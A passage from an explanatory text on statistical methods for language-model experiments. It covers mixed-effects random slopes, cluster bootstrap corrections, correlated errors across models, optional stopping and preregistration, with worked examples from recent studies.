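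To bootstrap, the researcher redraws whole prompts, keeping each prompt's runs from both conditions together. Redrawing only the runs within each prompt would treat these ten prompts as the only ones of interest. In the illustration, that would give a standard error of about 4.5, when the right figure for prompts in general is 6.5.

When several models each run several prompts, a **mixed-effects model** can estimate all the parts together. For a run on model i with prompt j, let x be 0 in the baseline condition and 1 in the treatment condition. Then

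outcome = a + b x + (m_i + M_i x) + (p_j + P_j x) + (c_ij + C_ij x) + run noise

Here a is the average outcome in the baseline and b is the average effect. The lowercase terms m_i, p_j and c_ij are **random intercepts**, which shift both conditions equally and so cancel out of the effect. The capital terms are **random slopes**. M_i is how much the effect on model i differs from the average, P_j is the same for prompt j, and C_ij is the remaining difference specific to that pair of model and prompt. The software treats each term as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates the variances.

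If each of I models runs each of J prompts r times per condition, the squared standard error of b is

V_M/I + V_P/J + V_C/(I × J) + 2 × SD²/(I × J × r)

More runs reduce only the last term. More prompts reduce every term except the first, which only more models can reduce.

Researchers often leave out the random slopes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends in a note adding slopes where the condition varies within items, but its sample code has only random intercepts. Leaving out the slopes amounts to assuming that the effect is the same for every model and prompt, so the standard error omits the variation that the experiment was meant to measure.

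Bouleimen and colleagues use a mixed-effects model that gives each statement and each set of feeds its own baseline, but assumes that repetition has the same effect on all 100 statements. For the model Gemma, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03. A separate regression on the 100 statement averages gives an increase of 0.87 for a statement with a neutral rating, with a standard error of about 0.11. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but the regression also shows that the effect is smaller for statements that Gemma already rates as true, so the assumption of a constant effect is wrong. Gemma's effect is large enough to remain significant with the larger standard error. An effect of 0.10 on the model Llama, which is highly significant in the mixed-effects model, may not be.

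### Why three to five models are too few

The mixed-effects model needs an estimate of V_M, the variance of the effect between models, and a handful of models can't provide a good one, just as a small pilot study can't for the spread between runs. If the models were a random sample and their effects followed a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere in these ranges:

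| Models | True SD, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

In Kishore's simulation, the 95% interval for the variance in strictness among three models runs from 0.020 to 4.136, a roughly 200-fold range. With so few models, software may also estimate the variance at exactly zero and so treat the models as equally strict. A Bayesian analysis avoids the zero, but its estimate depends heavily on the prior.

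*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main analyses with six models as a random factor and acknowledged that its estimate of the variance between them was very imprecise. This check used only a random intercept, which let the models differ in how often they hallucinated but not in how much conversation memory changed that rate. It therefore doesn't show that the effect of memory holds for other models.

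When an experiment uses only a few models, it is usually better to treat them as fixed, report the effect on each and limit the claim to those models, because an average can hide large differences between them. In the news-feed experiment, repetition changed truth ratings by +1.01 on Qwen, +0.98 on Gemma, +0.10 on Llama and −0.04 on GPT-5-nano. The average is +0.51, which is not close to any of the four effects, and a t interval with models as units runs from −0.4 to +1.4.

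Even the two similar results, from Gemma and Qwen, have different interpretations. Repetition raised Gemma's ratings of truth more than its ratings of importance, interest or sentiment, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Qwen's ratings of importance rose even more than its ratings of truth, which suggests a general preference for familiar statements. A team that tested only one of these models would have reached a clear conclusion that did not hold for the other three.

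### The wild cluster bootstrap

Many studies have thousands of observations in a few **clusters**, groups of observations that share something, such as a task or a prompt. The usual remedy is a cluster-robust standard error, which adds up the regression's errors within each cluster before measuring their spread. This standard error works well with many clusters but tends to be too small with few. Kazemi and colleagues cite a common guideline of applying a correction when there are fewer than 30 clusters.

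The **wild cluster bootstrap** is such a correction. It keeps every cluster in the data and changes the signs of the errors:

1. Fit the regression with the effect fixed at zero, and save each observation's predicted value and its error.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On heads, keep all the errors in that cluster. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add the errors back to the predicted values to get a new data set in which the condition has no true effect.
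4. Fit the full regression to the new data, and divide the estimated effect by its cluster-robust standard error to get a t statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of t statistics at least as far from zero as the one from the real data.

Because all the errors in a cluster change sign together, the new data sets preserve the dependence within clusters.

Kazemi and colleagues had 37,707 responses but only 22 tasks, one for each role. Switching from questions to scripts lowered the score by 0.72 (t = −3.69), pooled over models and languages. The ordinary calculation gives p = 0.0002, and the wild cluster bootstrap, with 4,999 draws, gives p = 0.0018. Most of the increase comes from the small number of clusters, since a t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom gives about 0.0014 without the bootstrap.

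The conclusion holds here but changes in a second version of the analysis. Answers to direct questions had five possible scores, while scripts had only three. When the researchers reduced the answers to the same three scores, the effect fell to −0.54 and the p-value rose from 0.044 to 0.053 with the correction.

The method doesn't help much in a study with five models, because the p-value can't fall below about 0.06. Five coin tosses have only 32 outcomes, and reversing all the signs leaves the size of the t statistic unchanged. The choice of cluster also determines what the result can be generalized to. Kazemi and colleagues clustered by task, so their result supports a claim about other roles, but not about other models or templates. The effect on individual models ranged from −1.09 to +0.26.

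### The budget discussion on eight more models

Zheng and colleagues repeated their comparison of agents that talk with agents that don't on five more models, with three runs per condition in each scenario. They later tested five models with eight runs in one condition and five in the other. Two of these models were also in the earlier test, and their three runs per condition from that test are counted again in the later one.

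| Model | First test, average of both scenarios | Later test, Greenfield | Later test, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +3.125 | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +1.073 | | |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.323 | +0.533 (p = 0.11) | +1.125 (p = 0.0008) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.125 | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.094 | +0.112 (p = 0.11) | +0.003 (p = 1.00) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | | +1.645 (p = 0.0008) | +1.289 (p = 0.0008) |
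| Seed-2.0-mini | | +0.631 (p = 0.0008) | +0.836 (p = 0.0008) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | | +0.108 (p = 0.81) | +0.295 (p = 0.48) |

All five averages in the first test are positive. If each model were equally likely to give a positive or a negative result, all five would be positive with probability (1/2)⁵, or 0.031, which is the p-value of a one-sided sign test. The two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

The DeepSeek-V3 result is doubtful because the runs with and without interaction used different model identifiers, and Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether these referred to the same version. Excluding that result leaves four out of four, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625.

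The later tests are stronger evidence because they can detect an effect on a single model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini show clear effects in both scenarios, and Llama-4-Scout does in one. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash provide almost no information, because its answers differed by 4.85 points when it completed the same questionnaire twice with an identical prompt. That is close to the 5.67 points expected from random answers.

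The shared sign makes it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to the original Qwen model. The effect's size varies widely, from almost nothing to more than three points. The five averages in the first test have a mean of 0.95, but two thirds of their total comes from Qwen3-VL-32B, and a t interval with models as units runs from −0.6 to +2.5. Every model also received the same scenarios, briefs and questionnaire, so their agreement doesn't show whether the effect would hold with other prompts.

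A positive effect is also easy to get with this outcome, because drift adds up changes in either direction. Agents that don't talk drift only through sampling noise, while agents that talk have 30 rounds of history when they answer the second time. If that history affects their answers at all, it tends to increase drift. Agreement on how a particular trait changes would be more informative, but even results with the original model differ between scenarios. In Greenfield, its extraversion score rose by 0.30 relative to agents that didn't talk. In Riverton, it fell slightly, and the clearest changes were lower agreeableness and openness.

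### Models, tasks and scaffolds on agent leaderboards

Leaderboards offer many more models than a typical experiment. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 29,923 attempts by 54 models at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The models worked through 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. In the version of the analysis that left out one model at a time, the variance in success divided on average as follows:

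| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks within a benchmark | 32.8% |
| Benchmarks | 25.9% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |
| Particular combinations of task and scaffold | 5.2% |
| Models | 3.3% |
| Scaffolds | 2.0% |
| All other combinations | 7.3% |

A hard task lowers every model's score, so its effect cancels when all models attempt it, just as random intercepts do. The small share for models therefore doesn't mean that rankings are mostly noise. Rankings become less reliable when some combinations favor one model over another, especially pairings of a model with a scaffold.

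These combinations also limit what more tasks can achieve. On a single benchmark with a fixed number of scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

V_model / (V_model + V_model×scaffold / number of scaffolds)

even with infinitely many tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, on the other hand, would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also found that rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities of at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The same scores can thus support a claim about a product and be poor evidence for one about the model inside it.

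When the researchers left out each model in turn, the models' share of the variance stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%, so no single model determines the result. But removing one of 54 models could hardly change the share much. The study also counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, so removing one often leaves a closely related one in the data. As the researchers point out, the check doesn't test whether they could predict the performance or rank of a new model. Leaving out all the models from one developer would come closer to testing that.

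### Models that make the same mistakes

Treating models as independent cases assumes that they have little in common beyond what the claim already covers. Several recent studies found that their errors are strongly correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models make rough numerical estimates, such as the number of objects in a container. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For answers from two different models, the correlation was still 0.591. By the design-effect formula, thirty answers from different models are then worth

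30/(1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65

independent answers. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 1/0.591, or 1.7.

Larger commercial models show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

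These figures describe errors on individual questions, so they can't be converted directly into a number of independent experiments. Some of the correlation comes from questions that mislead all the models. The effect of a condition can still differ greatly between models, as it did in the news-feed experiment.

How much the similarity matters depends on the claim. A tendency that current language models share is part of what a claim about those models describes, but it may be an error in a claim about people or about future models with different training. Comparing current models can't reveal this. Fortuna and Bertalanič found such an error. Most of their models overestimated on average, so combining all 15 did not reduce the average bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9.

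Choosing models from different developers may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar between models that share a developer or a base architecture, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. *Correlated Errors* also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so an experiment limited to the strongest models may contain fewer independent cases than one with the same number of weaker models.

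## Checks chosen after the results are known

The stated error rate of a test or interval assumes that the researcher chose the outcome measure, prompts, exclusions and number of runs without looking at the results. If the researcher tries several versions and reports the one that worked, the real error rate is higher, and a chance result can pass every check.

### Ten outcomes and no effects

Suppose a condition has no effect on anything, and a researcher tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

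1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If there are no real effects and 20 independent outcomes are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Outcomes from the same runs are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but it stays above 5% unless the outcomes are duplicates.

The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each of the ten outcomes, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 40% to 4.9%. For larger numbers of comparisons, researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Both methods work only if the researcher counts every comparison, so a reader who sees one outcome with p = 0.03 can't correct for nine unreported ones.

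Other choices multiply the number of possible analyses. Five outcomes, three prompts and two rules for unreadable replies give 30. Looking for bugs only after disappointing results is enough to bias the findings, even if the researcher doesn't try all 30 analyses or intend to mislead anyone.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a result. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a neutral value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the test. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1.

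Some of that spread presumably reflects real differences between models and prompts. But there are 84 ways to choose three of the nine models, and a researcher could pick three that happen to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) advises never relying on a single configuration for a hypothesis test, but this helps only if researchers report every configuration they tried.

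Choices that look equally reasonable can also affect how well models imitate people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (Cummins, 2025) reanalyzed a published study with 66 configurations. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Searching through analyses raises the error rate even when a program does the searching. He, Wu and colleagues (*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, 2026) gave eleven language models experiments with randomly assigned treatments and no true effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its analysis and saw the estimated effect and interval after each round. The 95% intervals the models chose to report excluded zero 11.1% of the time, compared with 7.5% for their first analyses. When the researchers fixed the analysis of each batch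 of data before revealing its outcomes, the rate was 6.8%. The two lower rates are also above 5%, so searching was not the only problem with these intervals.

### Stopping when the interval excludes zero

A researcher can also search for a favorable result by adding runs. Suppose the first ten runs per condition give an interval that includes zero, so the researcher adds ten more, tests again, and continues until the interval excludes zero or the money runs out. The observed difference fluctuates as runs are added, so each test is another chance to find it unusually far from zero.

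The middle column of this table gives the resulting rate of false positives for equal batches and normally distributed averages:

| Number of tests | False positives if each test uses p < 0.05 | Threshold for each test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

A researcher who keeps adding runs and retesting without limit is certain to get a significant result eventually. This is a practical concern when a run costs a few cents. Stopping when the result is extreme also exaggerates the size of the effect.

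The last column shows the remedy that Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues apply to model evaluation in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026). They use Pocock's method from clinical trials, which sets one stricter threshold for all the tests but requires the researcher to fix the maximum number of tests in advance. Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate at or below the chosen level whenever the researcher stops, as *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains.

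Some Bayesians argue that their conclusions are valid under any stopping rule because they depend only on the prior and the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) invokes this principle. It concerns what to believe given the prior, and doesn't address how often a procedure goes wrong. With a flat prior, a 95% Bayesian interval for an average is almost the same as the ordinary confidence interval, so stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero produces false positives about as often with either one.

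A better rule from the same paper is to stop adding runs when the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. For an average, the width of the interval depends on the spread of the runs, not the size of the effect, so this rule doesn't favor finding an effect.

In Greenfield, the extra drift from talking to a partner had a p-value of 0.14, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 19 runs per condition. Adding runs to the existing ones until p fell below 0.05 would be optional stopping, which a new experiment with 19 runs per condition, analyzed on its own, would avoid.

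### Three checks on the same runs

The bootstrap, leave-one-out and checking each half of the rounds all reuse the same runs, so an effect that arose by chance in those runs tends to pass all three checks. Researchers may still report the three results as if they were separate confirmations.

With two conditions of five runs each and no true effect, the bootstrap percentile interval excludes zero in about 12% of experiments. The difference between conditions keeps its sign whichever run is left out in a little under 60%. It has the same sign in both halves of the rounds in 90%, if each half has five rounds and differences between runs that persist across rounds make up 80% of the variance. All three checks pass in about 12% of experiments, rather than the roughly 6% expected if they were independent, because an experiment that passes the bootstrap check almost always passes the other two.

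The bootstrap interval excludes zero only when the effect is larger than about 1.75 standard errors, and no single deletion can reverse an effect of that size. The halves can disagree in sign only if their difference is larger than their sum, which almost never happens when the overall effect is that large. Even if runs had no lasting component, the halves would disagree in only about 2.5% of results significant at the 5% level.

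Once the bootstrap interval excludes zero, passing a leave-one-out or round-subset check adds almost no evidence against chance. These checks can still reveal an odd run or a change over time, but a researcher who tries several subsets and reports only those that agree with the main result leaves out the failures, which carry most of the information.

Separate experiments can overlap in the same way. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found in two comparisons that switching to a stronger model helped one coding agent, pi, more than another, OpenCode, by 0.0092 in the first and 0.0097 in the second. But both comparisons use the same runs on the weaker model, where pi trailed by 0.0039, and that gap accounts for about two fifths of each figure. The researchers describe the comparisons as "not independent confirmations". Each separately contributes only pi's lead on its stronger model, 0.0053 in the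 first and 0.0058 in the second.

### Publishing the plan first

**Preregistration** means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. It spread through psychology after a 2015 project repeated published studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with less selection of favorable results, although researchers may also preregister different kinds of study.

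Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents need the same practice and offers a template for it. Researchers who use it state in advance:

- the exact model versions, sampling settings, and limits on tokens and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- the main outcome, the statistical test and how they will interpret it
- how they will handle refusals, unreadable replies and other exclusions
- every prompt, model and setting in a planned robustness check, all of which they must then report

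They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs. They may change the procedure during the study if the plan says when and how, for example by adding 500 tokens of context to the prompt if accuracy in pilot runs is below 20%. For the three checks, a useful plan would also specify the number of runs, the unit to resample and the subsets of rounds.

One objection to preregistration is that runs are too cheap for it to be worthwhile. Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated economic subjects, wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit how much researchers could search, and that something else must now do so. With published code, others can repeat the final version of an experiment but can't see the versions that the researchers abandoned.

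Anyone can check whether an effect was luck in one set of runs by running the same prompt again several times. But if the researcher tried fifteen prompts and kept the one that gave the effect, new runs of that prompt may well reproduce it every time, so the reader also needs to know about the other fourteen.

Exploration has produced some of the field's most interesting findings. Vaccaro argues that preregistration still allows it, as long as researchers label the results as exploratory and then test any surprise in a new preregistered experiment. That second experiment is easy to run because costs are low.

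The hardest objection is that a researcher can run the whole experiment, keep what worked and then register the plan, and nobody can verify that they didn't. Vaccaro's template requires a statement that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard. The researcher registers the plan and a list of eligible model families, then runs the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody outside the developer can have tried the prompts on that model before registering the plan.

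They tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was to judge which of two days of eating had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. They looked for prompts and settings that produced a false effect on one model, then checked whether the same configuration produced one on the next model. It failed to do so in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In their preregistered test, six of seven false effects did not carry over to the next model.

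These figures may overstate how well the method works. On the calorie task, Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, although statistical significance would require 59%. Some of the false effects could therefore have appeared and disappeared by chance. The method also tests a broader claim than many experiments make, because it would reject a real effect that is specific to one model. That helps when the claim is about language models in general, but not when a company is testing one product.

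A private plan is a weaker alternative to public registration. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied how to choose corrections for failed agent runs. They kept a dated plan and released it with their code, but they acknowledge that it was "not independently timestamped or publicly registered", so readers have to trust the dates. They do list the status of every analysis, and they report a planned analysis that was inconclusive under their own rule. After losing some runs and regenerating them, they published both the original estimate of the affected loss, 0.074, and the new one, 0.071.

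### Four exclusion rules in one table

Ten of the 312 runs in the main flight-delay experiment broke the task's data rules. Five trained on a labeled file meant only for evaluation, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were scoring. They included the seven highest scores, so excluding them could look like an attempt to shape the result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore show the main figures with and without each group:

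| Runs excluded | Runs left | Range of the six pairing averages | Typical SD within a pairing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312 | 0.0098 | 0.0133 | 0.8293 |
| Trained on the evaluation file | 307 | 0.0098 | 0.0111 | 0.8036 |
| Used features from the scored batch | 307 | 0.0095 | 0.0117 | 0.8293 |
| Both | 302 | 0.0095 | 0.0107 | 0.7695 |

Under every exclusion rule, results vary more between runs of the same pairing than between pairings. The exclusions matter more for planning how many runs to do. By the sample-size formula, distinguishing the best pairing from the worst takes about 20 runs of each if the ten runs are excluded and about 29 if they are included.

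The researchers also label each result by how it arose. They had planned to measure the spread between runs and to compare the two GLM models. They came up with the policy of keeping the best of three attempts only after they had scored the runs, so they call that result retrospective. The finding that the larger model helped one agent more is exploratory. They also added the test on the following year's flights late, but it used data that no earlier analysis had used, which makes it more convincing than another analysis of the old scores.

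### A ranking that its author took apart

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had eight models list the rules and conditions in prompt files, repeated each request two to five times, and ranked the models by how well each one's lists agreed across repeats. Sarkar then audited seven claims and assumptions behind the study. The only one that remained strongly supported was that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model. It ranked last in 99% of bootstrap resamples of the prompts, while the top two models each kept their rank in only 68%.

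Several results depended on choices that Sarkar had not documented. Some prompts were measured in more than one round, and an analyst could keep either the results from the round with the larger budget or the earliest results. Keeping the larger-budget results gives identical lists in 27.6% of model-prompt combinations, compared with 20.5% for the earliest results. The choice changes the figures for four of the eight models. Sarkar had kept the earliest results without recording that rule. A first attempt to compare the two rules understated the difference because it replaced only one model's figures.

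Another result depended on whether a tolerance was relative, as documented, or absolute, as implemented in the code. Of 98 combinations, 80 settled before the last repeat with a relative tolerance and 50 with an absolute one. Sarkar also withdrew a claim that two developers' models were inaccessible, because the most likely cause was a 60-second limit in the study's own software.

A ranking of eight models allows 28 pairwise comparisons, and Sarkar did not correct for them. The advice is to read such a ranking as three groups: clearly consistent, clearly inconsistent and undetermined. One audit can't show how common these problems are. This one was possible only because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. The provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the full study.

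### Two extra seeds

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested whether a language model can direct a laboratory search for better proteins. The model chooses which protein variants to measure next and how to adjust the program that predicts their quality. They replayed 36 existing data sets, revealing 96 measurements at a time. Their planned main test compared the language model with random adjustments, using three seeds per data set. The difference in ranking accuracy was −0.008 (95% interval −0.034 to +0.018), so they detected no advantage.

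With two more seeds, the difference became −0.012 (−0.034 to +0.010). Zeng and Luo call the larger analysis a sensitivity analysis, "not a replacement for the three-seed primary test". The label makes little difference here because both results are inconclusive. If the second interval had excluded zero, treating it as the main result would have been a form of optional stopping.

The five-seed result also includes the three old seeds, so it is not a second confirmation. The published averages imply a difference of about −0.018 for the two new seeds alone. That figure comes from new runs, but on the same 36 data sets.

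Zeng and Luo included a method only if it had complete runs on every data set, regardless of its results. They correct for all the declared comparisons, 84 per outcome in the main analysis, including those missing from the main text. They disclose that they chose the main way of splitting the data after a pilot on four data sets, and that they discarded an earlier set of runs because of a fault in the random numbers. Both decisions gave them some room for choice, which readers can take into account.

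### What a reader needs to redo the checks

The 13 published run averages are enough to repeat every Greenfield calculation on runs. For other experiments, a reader needs:

- every run's result, with its condition, prompt and seed, and its value in each round if the paper reports round subsets
- the unit that the researchers resampled or deleted, such as runs, pairs, prompts or agents
- all exclusions and failed runs, the rule behind them, when the researchers adopted it, and the result without it
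- the exact model version and the date of every run
- every subset, outcome, prompt and stopping point that the researchers tried, including those that weakened the effect
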